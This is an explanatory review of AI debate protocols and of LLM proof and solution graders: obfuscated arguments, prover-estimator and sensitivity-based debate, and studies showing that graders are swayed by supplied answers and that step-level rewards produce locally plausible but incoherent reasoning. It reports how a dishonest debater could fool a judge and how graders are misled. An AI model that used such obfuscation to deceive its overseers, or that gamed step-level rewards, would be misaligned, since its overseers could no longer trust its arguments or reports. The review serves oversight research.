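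When a critic can't find the bad step in an argument, debate loses much of the work it was supposed to save. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses debates in which an AI system's steps are too complicated for a human to judge directly. Suppose a plan has 1,000 such steps, and explaining each one to a human takes another 1,000 steps. If the critic can point to the bad step, the debaters write out only the plan and that one explanation, about 2,000 steps in total. If not, the critic may have to go through all one million explanatory steps.

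### Why honest arguments look the same

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that people can normally find mistakes in a proof like hers, whereas nobody expects to find the factors of RSA-2048 by searching. Her opponent's failure to find an error would then count in her favour.

They worry more about ordinary arguments. For every physics puzzle they studied, they believe a dishonest debater could give an obfuscated argument that a judge couldn't tell from an honest one. Length and complexity weren't reliable signs of dishonesty, since the honest arguments were long and complicated too. They partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete.

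In those honest arguments, the debaters disagreed most about a claim at the end of a branch when one was nearly certain of it and the other was 96% confident. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano think that is unreasonable to ask. Yet such small differences can decide the whole argument. If 30 independent claims each had a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 29%.

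Another possible sign of obfuscation is that the argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the conclusion, but honest experts also give such arguments. A physicist may recognise the answer from experience and then have to construct a long explanation for a judge who lacks that experience. Even though the physicist knows the subject well, she may not be able to find an error in this explanation quickly.

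*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a possible test in which the critic asks the other debater to solve related problems that she has built around solutions she already knows. In the factoring example, she might multiply two large primes and ask him which range contains a factor. If he can't answer, his failure to find factors of RSA-2048 is no evidence that there are none. The test works for some problems but not others, partly because a critic can't always create a related problem with a known solution.

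### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the critic has to do. Instead of finding the flaw, the critic only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. They call the debater who makes the argument Alice, or the prover, and the critic Bob, or the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
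2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His estimate for one may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The judge works out what Bob's new estimates imply about the original claim. If they differ from his first estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
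5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, with higher stakes each time.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and Bob's estimate is compared with that judgement.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, while also saying that they can't all be true. Suppose Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true, and she gains 0.1, the amount by which Bob's estimate was too low. One time in ten it is false, and she loses 0.9. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She could gain more only if she knew which subclaim is false, or knew better than Bob where his estimates are wrong.

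An honest Alice has a different problem when a true conclusion depends on 40 true subclaims. Bob could give each subclaim a 98% chance of being true and the conclusion a 45% chance. These estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. When she picks a subclaim to continue with, Bob's estimate for it is off by only two percentage points, although his estimate for the conclusion is off by 55.

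The protocol therefore needs Alice to have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probabilities of its subclaims by less than ε always changes the probability of the main claim by less than ρε. Their main result uses ρ = ½, so an error at least halves as it passes from the subclaims to the claim they support. With ε = 0.02, the main claim's probability must change by less than one percentage point. In the 40-step argument, it changes by 55 points. If a conclusion needs only two of three independent sources to be right, its probability changes by about a tenth of a point.

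### What the protocol guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a positive average reward against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. The proof depends on the rising stakes. A dishonest Bob may keep his estimates consistent for several rounds, but eventually he has to move toward the truth or face the human judge. Alice's gain in that round then outweighs her earlier losses.

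They also prove that a dishonest Alice can't do well by obfuscating. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob with comparable abilities whose estimates she can't tell from the truth on average, so she can't predict the direction of his errors. This holds even if her argument is unstable and contains subclaims that neither can settle, so stability is needed only for a correct argument to win. If the conditions for an honest Alice hold on nearly all questions, an Alice trained to maximize her reward against Bob's best replies will answer more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly, which is 92% for ε = 0.02.

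This result concerns only Alice's average over many questions, so a judge may still be misled on a particular question. The computation Bob needs also grows with 4 to the power of the number of subclaims in a round, a factor of about a thousand for five subclaims and a million for ten. Finally, the proof builds Bob by a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would produce him.

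Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the protocol, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Alice and Bob are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were much stronger.

### Whether honest arguments are stable

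Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is natural to demand stability when the evidence is uncertain. Researchers who combine many scientific studies often leave out one at a time to see whether the result changes, and distrust a result that depends on a single study. They also show how to make an argument stable when each judgement it needs has enough independent pieces of evidence. A majority vote among these pieces replaces the single judgement, so a few errors have little effect.

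But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. For example, the newspaper and the website that relied on each other about a phone battery would count as separate evidence. If the judge wrongly treats them as independent, the vote may support a false conclusion, and a debate that correctly follows the vote will support it too. The assumption of independence, which was needed only to let honest arguments win, then becomes necessary for safety as well.

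Beth Barnes, who had described the original problem, made a more basic objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She praised the mathematics but noted that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples that she and Christiano had given. The difficulty in those examples was to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, because a judge who only needed to avoid being fooled could reject both.

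Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, thought the result should change more minds, since it shows that obfuscation prevents some honest arguments from winning but doesn't let dishonest ones win. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem that way. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. He noted that it is unclear what would count as independent evidence there.

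The answer also matters for *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. The sketch relies on the protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments and lists stability among its assumptions.

### Making fragile arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim for the next round.

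In their example, a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper chosen at random from the 66 has about a one in four chance of being wrong. If she instead says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would remove her majority, and a random choice might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules, Bob can reject this second argument without finding an error in it.

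The chances multiply when a debate has several rounds. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false subclaim in each round, he has at least a one in 64 chance of reaching, after three rounds, a false claim that the human judge can recognise. Repeating the debate about 290 times would then expose Alice with 99% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level instead would take about 970,000 judgements.

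This works for the same class of stable problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. The guarantees hold for each question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for a given argument if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To verify more fragile arguments efficiently, a protocol would need additional knowledge, such as how the answers to different questions are related.

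A correct argument can therefore still be rejected. An argument that needs all 40 of its steps is as fragile as the claim about 50 papers, because one wrong step breaks it and checking one step at random has only a 1 in 40 chance of finding the error. Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to distrust such an argument when every step depends on fuzzy human judgement. This is sensible for a literature review, but a long mathematical proof has to be checked in some other way, such as with a proof assistant.

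Neither protocol has much experimental support yet. The debate experiments with language models that Li and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024, before either protocol existed. In his exchange with Barnes, Irving said that later studies of debate and similar methods had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted experiments in which well-trained judges study each question in depth, and wanted them to test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they do slightly better than judges without a debate.

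## What graders catch reading step by step and reading the whole

If valid steps can add up to an unsound conclusion, readers who check an argument line by line should tend to miss faults in its overall structure. Mathematics education researchers looked for this tendency in people long before anyone trained a process reward model (PRM).

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden asked eight undergraduates to judge four student arguments for one theorem, that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is. Only one of the four was a proof. Another in effect proved the converse, that n² is a multiple of 3 whenever n is. The algebra for the converse is correct (if n = 3m, then n² = 9m²), but it doesn't prove the theorem. The students noticed mistakes in details more readily than faults of this kind. At first only 46% of their judgements were correct, but by the end of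 the interviews, in which they reread the arguments and answered questions about them, 81% were. Being asked again about the whole argument seems to have helped, although the extra time may have helped too.

Experts seem to read differently, but researchers disagree about how. Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians check arguments and reported in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008) that they tended to work out an argument's structure before checking its lines. When they doubted a line, they sometimes proved it or tried examples.

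Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tested this account by tracking the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), they reported no sign that the mathematicians skimmed an argument before reading it closely. But the mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, presumably to work out the unstated reason connecting them. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. Even the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid.

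In 2013, Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos disputed the conclusion about skimming. The two kinds of evidence are hard to compare, because interviews depend on what mathematicians say they do, and an eye tracker can't record what a reader takes in at a glance. A short argument may also not need a skim first. In all three studies, though, the readers had the complete argument in front of them, so the difficulty for students who missed a structural fault was where they directed their attention.

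Even readers who agree that an argument is faulty often disagree about where it goes wrong. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators each looked for the first false step in 18 physics solutions by language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step, or 64% if adjacent steps counted as agreement. They disagreed most about how to treat an approach that the solver tried and then abandoned. Any score for locating the first error depends on labels like these.

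### Small steps with the whole proof in view

When a machine grader switches from reading a whole proof to judging it step by step, two things usually change at once. The grader judges smaller pieces, and it may also see less of the rest. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, changed mainly the first. His system is an agent, a language model that works through a task over many rounds and keeps notes in files. It proceeds as follows:

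1. It divides the proof into minimal deductions and marks each one "open".
2. It picks the most critical open step and writes out a longer version that reaches the same claim by the same route.
3. It lists what the longer version relies on under three headings: statements from the proof that are in force at that point, results from outside the proof, and routine background such as basic logic.
4. For every outside result, it writes the exact statement, gives a proof or a precise source, and checks that the result applies here.
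5. It marks the step "verified" if nothing is missing. It marks it "flawed" only if it can name a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. Otherwise the step stays open, or the agent splits it into smaller ones.
6. It re-examines every supposed flaw to rule out a mere quibble about wording or convention.

The agent accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

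This procedure puts the burden of proof on the argument. The agent has to write out the missing reasoning, and when it can't, the step stays open even if nobody has shown it to be false. A model asked only whether a line is correct may approve it because it looks familiar. The first heading also makes the agent check that an assumption is still in force, which a grader can't tell from two lines alone. The steps are very small, but the agent doesn't grade them in isolation, because it can consult the entire proof and keeps a record of which steps depend on which.

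Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs of research problems from First Proof, of which 11 were valid and 10 invalid. He compared it with two models that read the whole proof and with one that judged each sentence in turn without the three lists. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a method also had to identify a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct overall (of 21) |
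|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent, using Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The whole-proof readers thus caught about eight of the ten invalid proofs. According to Sun, the proofs they missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous. The agent accepted no invalid proof, which is evidence against the idea that checking small steps makes a grader miss bad arguments.

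The table gives less support to the agent's elaborate procedure. Without the lists of premises and theorems, judging one sentence at a time raised the same model's total from 15.33 to 18. Adding the lists left the total at 18, because the model rejected one more invalid proof but also one more valid one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to accept an invalid proof than to reject a valid one.

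The agent failed to verify three valid proofs, and Sun traces all three failures to conventions that the proofs left unstated. One proof relied on a group being linear, meaning that matrices can represent its elements. Specialists assume this, but the general definition does not guarantee it. The other two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's stated condition allows some of these entries to be zero, but experts assume they are positive in practice. The agent accepted the proof about the group when it was given the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. For that proof, it had lacked outside context that smaller steps would not have supplied.

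The sample is small and not random. Sun took eight of the invalid proofs from expert critiques, which he searched for unambiguous breakdowns, and added two more because they were especially deceptive. A method that catches 74% of such proofs would catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the difference between ten and eight could easily be due to chance.

Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly from a single prompt when he asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, instead of asking whether the proof was correct. He suspects that the model had learned from public discussions of these proofs. That is plausible, and he discarded runs of his own agent whose logs mentioned First Proof. But the result might also mean that the wording of the question matters as much as the size of the steps.

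### Physics solutions with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because they varied what the graders could see while keeping the solutions the same. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a solution in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, none of which had planted errors, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but contained a false step.

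Physicists labelled 174 of the chains, and two language models labelled all of them through a structured debate. On those 174 chains, the two sets of labels agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether the chain contained an error. When both sets marked a faulty step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

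Eight other models then graded the chains under several conditions. In most conditions, the grader saw the whole chain and had to say whether it contained an error and, if so, where the first one was. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed chains flagged and the share of clean chains passed, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives averages over the eight graders.

| What the grader saw | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
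|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with the earlier steps | 61.4% | 19.6% |
| The whole chain | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| The whole chain and an unverified answer, which was in fact correct | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| The whole chain and an answer described as known to be correct | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| The whole chain, then the known answer after a first verdict | 78.3% | 41.8% |

Most of the large improvement that graders seem to get from knowing the answer has little to do with reading the argument. A rule that ignores the reasoning and flags every chain with a wrong answer would score 88.8%. It would catch 83 of the 107 flawed chains (77.6%) and pass all 130 clean ones. It would miss the other 24 flawed chains, which reach the right answer through a false step, and would never locate an error.

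The graders' results follow the same pattern. On the 83 wrong-answer chains, knowing the answer raised the share they flagged by 29.9 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, one of the weakest graders, flagged 96.2% of these chains, almost as many as Claude Fable 5 with 98.8%. On the 24 right-answer chains with an error, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). That decline may be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

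A grader who knows the correct answer can tell that a solution with a wrong answer contains an error somewhere. If a flawed solution reaches the correct answer, the grader has to find the error by checking the reasoning. The graders' instructions included a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, but that doesn't make the error easier to find.

A correct answer also gives a grader good reason to be less suspicious. About 45% of all chains contain an error, but only 16% of those that reach the right answer do (24 of 154). A grader who accounts for this will raise fewer false alarms on clean chains but may miss more of the 24 flawed ones. When the researchers considered only chains with correct answers, these two effects nearly cancelled, and balanced accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 59.7%.

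The last row of the table comes from graders who committed to a verdict before learning the answer. Once they knew it, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer chains they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer chains with errors. Some also withdrew correct objections. Compared with graders who were asked to reconsider without learning the answer, those who learned it withdrew an additional 41.4% of their objections to clean chains and 18.9% of their objections to the 24.

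Graders also placed the error too late more often when they knew the answer. They named a step after the first error in 34.7% of flawed chains, up from 20.9% without the answer. They may have started from the wrong conclusion and worked backwards, but Yeadon and colleagues note that their experiment can't confirm this.

### When the supplied answer is false

The researchers then tested directly how much a supplied answer sways the graders. They took 82 of the wrong-answer chains and told seven of the graders that each chain's wrong answer was known to be correct. They left the reasoning and its errors unchanged.

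When graders were given a false answer that agreed with the chain, the share of chains they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. Stronger graders were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these chains without an answer, but only 19.2% with the false one.

Graders given the false answer often passed flawed chains even when they could find the error without it. In 177 cases, a grader given no answer had identified the exact step that contained the first error. Graders passed only two of these chains when given the true answer, but 98 when given the false one.

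The reverse also happened. For 50 clean chains, the researchers supplied a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The grader flagged errors 58 points more often, and 82.9% of the new objections blamed a step in the middle of the chain, labeled as correct, instead of the conclusion. A list of errors by step number can therefore look like the result of careful reading when the grader was reacting to the final answer.

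False answer keys also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the official answers wrong or physically defective. They corrected the keys before their main experiment, but a developer who used the originals would sometimes unknowingly give graders a false answer.

### What the 24 errors were

Not all of the 24 right-answer chains are unsound arguments, because the researchers labelled a chain as flawed if any step asserted something false, even if the solver later corrected it or never used it. Eight of the errors were in exploratory passages or were corrected before the conclusion, and seven were in extra claims that the question didn't require. Another seven were calculation or algebra errors that didn't change the answer. In one of these, the same wrong factor appeared in two expressions that the solver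 multiplied together, and it had no effect because its square is 1.

Only two chains had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. One question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes certain properties, including whether the last property in a group goes up or down. The solver explained why an amplitude decreases, but the property was a resonance frequency. The frequency also decreases, because the mute adds mass, so "down" was correct. The other question asked how many values in a physical model lie below 14. The solver wrongly argued that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

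Graders without the answer flagged these two chains 88% of the time, and graders with it 56%. Graders may notice serious errors more often than harmless ones, which they flagged about half the time, but two chains are far too few to establish a difference. The average over all 24 may therefore understate how well the graders detect arguments that really fail. The labels are also uncertain. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24, and the people and models who wrote the labels knew the correct answer, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in other right-answer chains.

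### One step at a time

In the step-by-step condition, which comes close to isolated grading, a grader saw the question and the chain up to the current step. It had to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps and decide only whether the current one introduced the first error. An objection to any step was enough to flag the chain.

When reading step by step, the graders did slightly worse than when they read the complete chain. Their balanced accuracy was 2.3 points lower, and the rate at which they identified the exact location of the first error was 6.5 points lower. They missed 42.2% of errors, compared with 38.3% for complete chains. Critics of isolated grading would expect a drop, but this one is small compared with the differences between graders, whose balanced accuracy on complete chains ranged from 52.5% to 84.4%.

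Yeadon and colleagues caution that this condition changes several things at once. It hides the later steps, divides the chain into pieces and requires a separate decision on each one, so false alarms can accumulate in long chains. But the extra decisions can't easily explain the higher miss rate, because if one objection is enough to flag a chain, more opportunities to object should mean fewer missed errors. Errors were probably harder to recognise either because the later steps were missing or because graders were told to consider only the current one.

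False alarm rates varied widely between graders. Fable 5 passed 96.7% of the clean chains when it judged them step by step and 96.1% when it read them whole. The weakest grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, flagged about 82% of clean chains step by step, which would make it useless for deciding when to interrupt a model at work. It flagged even more of them, 92%, when it read them whole, so its main problem was poor judgement in general rather than reading in steps.

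To separate the two effects, a grader would have to judge every step while seeing the entire chain. Yeadon and colleagues did not test this, but a newer PRM does it.

### Adding later steps and earlier verdicts

GPRM, the PRM from Zhang and colleagues, judges one step at a time but takes more input than an ordinary PRM. It receives the question, all the earlier steps with its verdict on each, the current step, and everything that follows. Before giving a verdict, it writes a short analysis under four headings: whether the step is consistent with earlier ones, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it helps answer the question, and whether it is correct in itself.

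Later steps can help a grader judge a solver's exploratory steps. Suppose a chain contains the line "so x = 4" and, two lines later, "but x = 4 fails the second equation, so we need another value". A grader who sees only the first line may report it as the first error, but one who reads on can see that the solver tried the value and discarded it. Zhang and colleagues report that without later steps, their model located the first error in 49.2% of cases and named the wrong step in 37.6%. With later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, largely because it stopped marking such discarded attempts as errors.

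They also removed parts of the input from the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version after its first stage of training. The ProcessBench score combines the share of flawed chains in which the model locates the first error with the share of correct chains it marks as correct.

| Input to the model | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Without later steps | 56.3 | 71.6 |
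| Without earlier verdicts | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| Without either | 57.0 | 66.2 |

The model judged equally small steps in every row, so the drops in score come from hiding context. Removing the later steps lowered the score by 16 points on ProcessBench but hardly changed it on PRMBench. One likely reason is that ProcessBench contains models' own solutions, in which it can be unclear which step first went wrong, whereas the errors in PRMBench are deliberate changes to correct solutions and may be visible where they occur. Earlier verdicts seem to help on ProcessBench only if the model can also see the later steps, since without those steps it scored about the same whether or not it saw the verdicts.

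The drop may be exaggerated. Zhang and colleagues trained the model with the full input, so its score could have fallen partly because the shortened input differed from what it was trained on. A PRM trained from the start without later steps might score higher than 56.3.

The model may also use later steps as a clue to the outcome. In the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues had to complete PRM800K chains that stopped at the first error, and they kept only continuations that led to a wrong answer. This gives the model little practice with chains in which an error precedes a right answer, the kind that Yeadon's graders found difficult.

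When a chain is already finished, including the later steps increased the amount of text the model processed by only 9.6%. When a PRM guides a solver during its work, the later steps don't exist yet, so each of eight candidate steps first has to be extended into a complete solution. This increased the amount of text by 71.7%, but it raised the average accuracy of the answers on six mathematics collections from 48.6% to 55.0%.

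Reading the whole solution doesn't make up for a weak grader. The 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, while o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, had scored 87.9 without any training as a PRM. GPRM's approach seems to carry over to other tasks, though. On a collection of failed attempts by AI agents to shop online, carry out household tasks in a text simulation or answer research questions, the larger version located the earliest error 54.0% of the time, compared with 45.0% for AgentDebug, a method based on GPT-4.1.

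### Awarding points in olympiad proofs

Rubrics raise a related problem, because they divide a proof into parts that may depend on one another. In one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove that the digits of nᵏ in a certain base all exceed a given d once n is a large enough odd number. The rubric gives a point for an expression for each digit, and the rest of the proof uses that expression to show the digits are large. If the expression is wrong, the later algebra may be faultless but doesn't apply to the actual digits. A grader who compares each part with the rubric separately could still award points for that algebra.

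Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed a test to account for this dependence in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They took correct solutions to the competition's six problems and inserted errors that should lose particular points on the rubric. An error in a fundamental step usually also led to deductions on later parts that relied on that step. The test has 48 solutions, each with a grade from 0 to 7 that two annotators checked.

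The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa. If O is the observed number of solutions that receive grades i and j from two graders, and E is the number expected by chance, then

kappa = 1 − Σ w(i, j) O(i, j) / Σ w(i, j) E(i, j), with w(i, j) = (i − j)² / 49.

The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two human experts' agreement was 0.76, and their grades were within one point of each other for 85% of the solutions.

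No model matched them. With the rubric and a reference solution, all the models stayed below 0.70, and without either, the best reached 0.53. This comparison changes the context, not the size of the steps, and the added context helped most models. The exceptions included two smaller models, GPT-5-mini, whose average agreement fell from 0.46 to 0.42 with the added context, and Qwen3-8B, whose agreement fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Ospanov and colleagues found that such models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

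Several models also gave scores that were far too high when they had the rubric. Out of 7 points, Qwen3-8B awarded 2.9 too many on average and GPT-4o 3.1, while GPT-5 awarded about 1.0 too many. These averages don't show whether the models gave credit for steps that rest on a false one or failed to notice the false step, since either would inflate the scores.

The researchers' own method asks a question about the proof as a whole. A model first writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair each justification is, over a total of 16 rounds. To decide which grade g to examine in round t, the method picks the one with the highest value of

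(average rating of g so far) + c √(2 ln t / N(g)),

where N(g) is the number of times it has already examined that grade. The second term is larger for grades that have had little attention, so the method keeps returning to promising grades without ignoring the others. The constant c, which they set to 0.25, controls the balance.

This method raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with a majority vote among 16 ordinary gradings using the best of three prompts. Agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. Having to defend a total may force a model to consider how the parts fit together, but arguing for every grade could also help by making it consider more possibilities. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't yet grade a proof of a new theorem.

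### Rewarding steps, answers or both

The studies so far used graders to evaluate finished work. When the same judgements serve as rewards, a model can learn to produce whatever scores well. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared rewards for steps, for answers and for mixtures of the two. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters, on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The total reward was

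R = λ × (share of correct steps) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0).

A program, rather than a grader, checked each step and counted it as correct if its numbers matched the calculations in a reference solution. The program also penalised chains more than one and a half times as long as the reference. The researchers then had the trained models answer all 1,319 test questions, and assessed whether the chains for 45 of those questions were free of contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps.

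| Weight on steps (λ) | Correct answers | Logically coherent chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the individual steps produced the most correct answers but the fewest coherent chains. Only 64% of the step-trained model's steps matched the reference calculations, compared with 77% for the answer-trained model, and its chains differed more from the reference in length. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which claims that rewarding only steps gave more valid steps and chains closer to the reference length than rewarding only answers. Using GPT-4o to classify the errors, the researchers often found contradictions in the step-trained model's chains. They suggest that rewarding steps this way can encourage "locally plausible but globally inconsistent reasoning".

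The reward helps explain this, because each matching calculation earns credit by itself. The model isn't directly penalised if two steps contradict each other or a correct number appears without a reason. This is an extreme form of isolated grading, since the program doesn't check how a step follows from earlier ones or how later ones use it. A PRM that reads the prefix might have penalised some of these chains.

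The step reward also uses more information than the answer reward, because it draws on a key to every intermediate calculation, and the last calculation in a GSM8K solution is normally the answer. The ten-point advantage in correct answers may therefore come from the more detailed keys, and it doesn't show that a grader's opinion of each step would be equally useful.

Adding a 10% weight on the final answer raised the number of coherent chains from about 10 to 27 out of 45, while the steps remained just as small. That would be a large benefit from a small reward for the result of the whole chain. But the researchers trained each model only once, and accuracy dropped at λ = 0.1, which shows that the results don't change smoothly with the weight. The models are also tiny by current standards, at half a billion parameters, and a larger model might produce coherent chains under any of these rewards.
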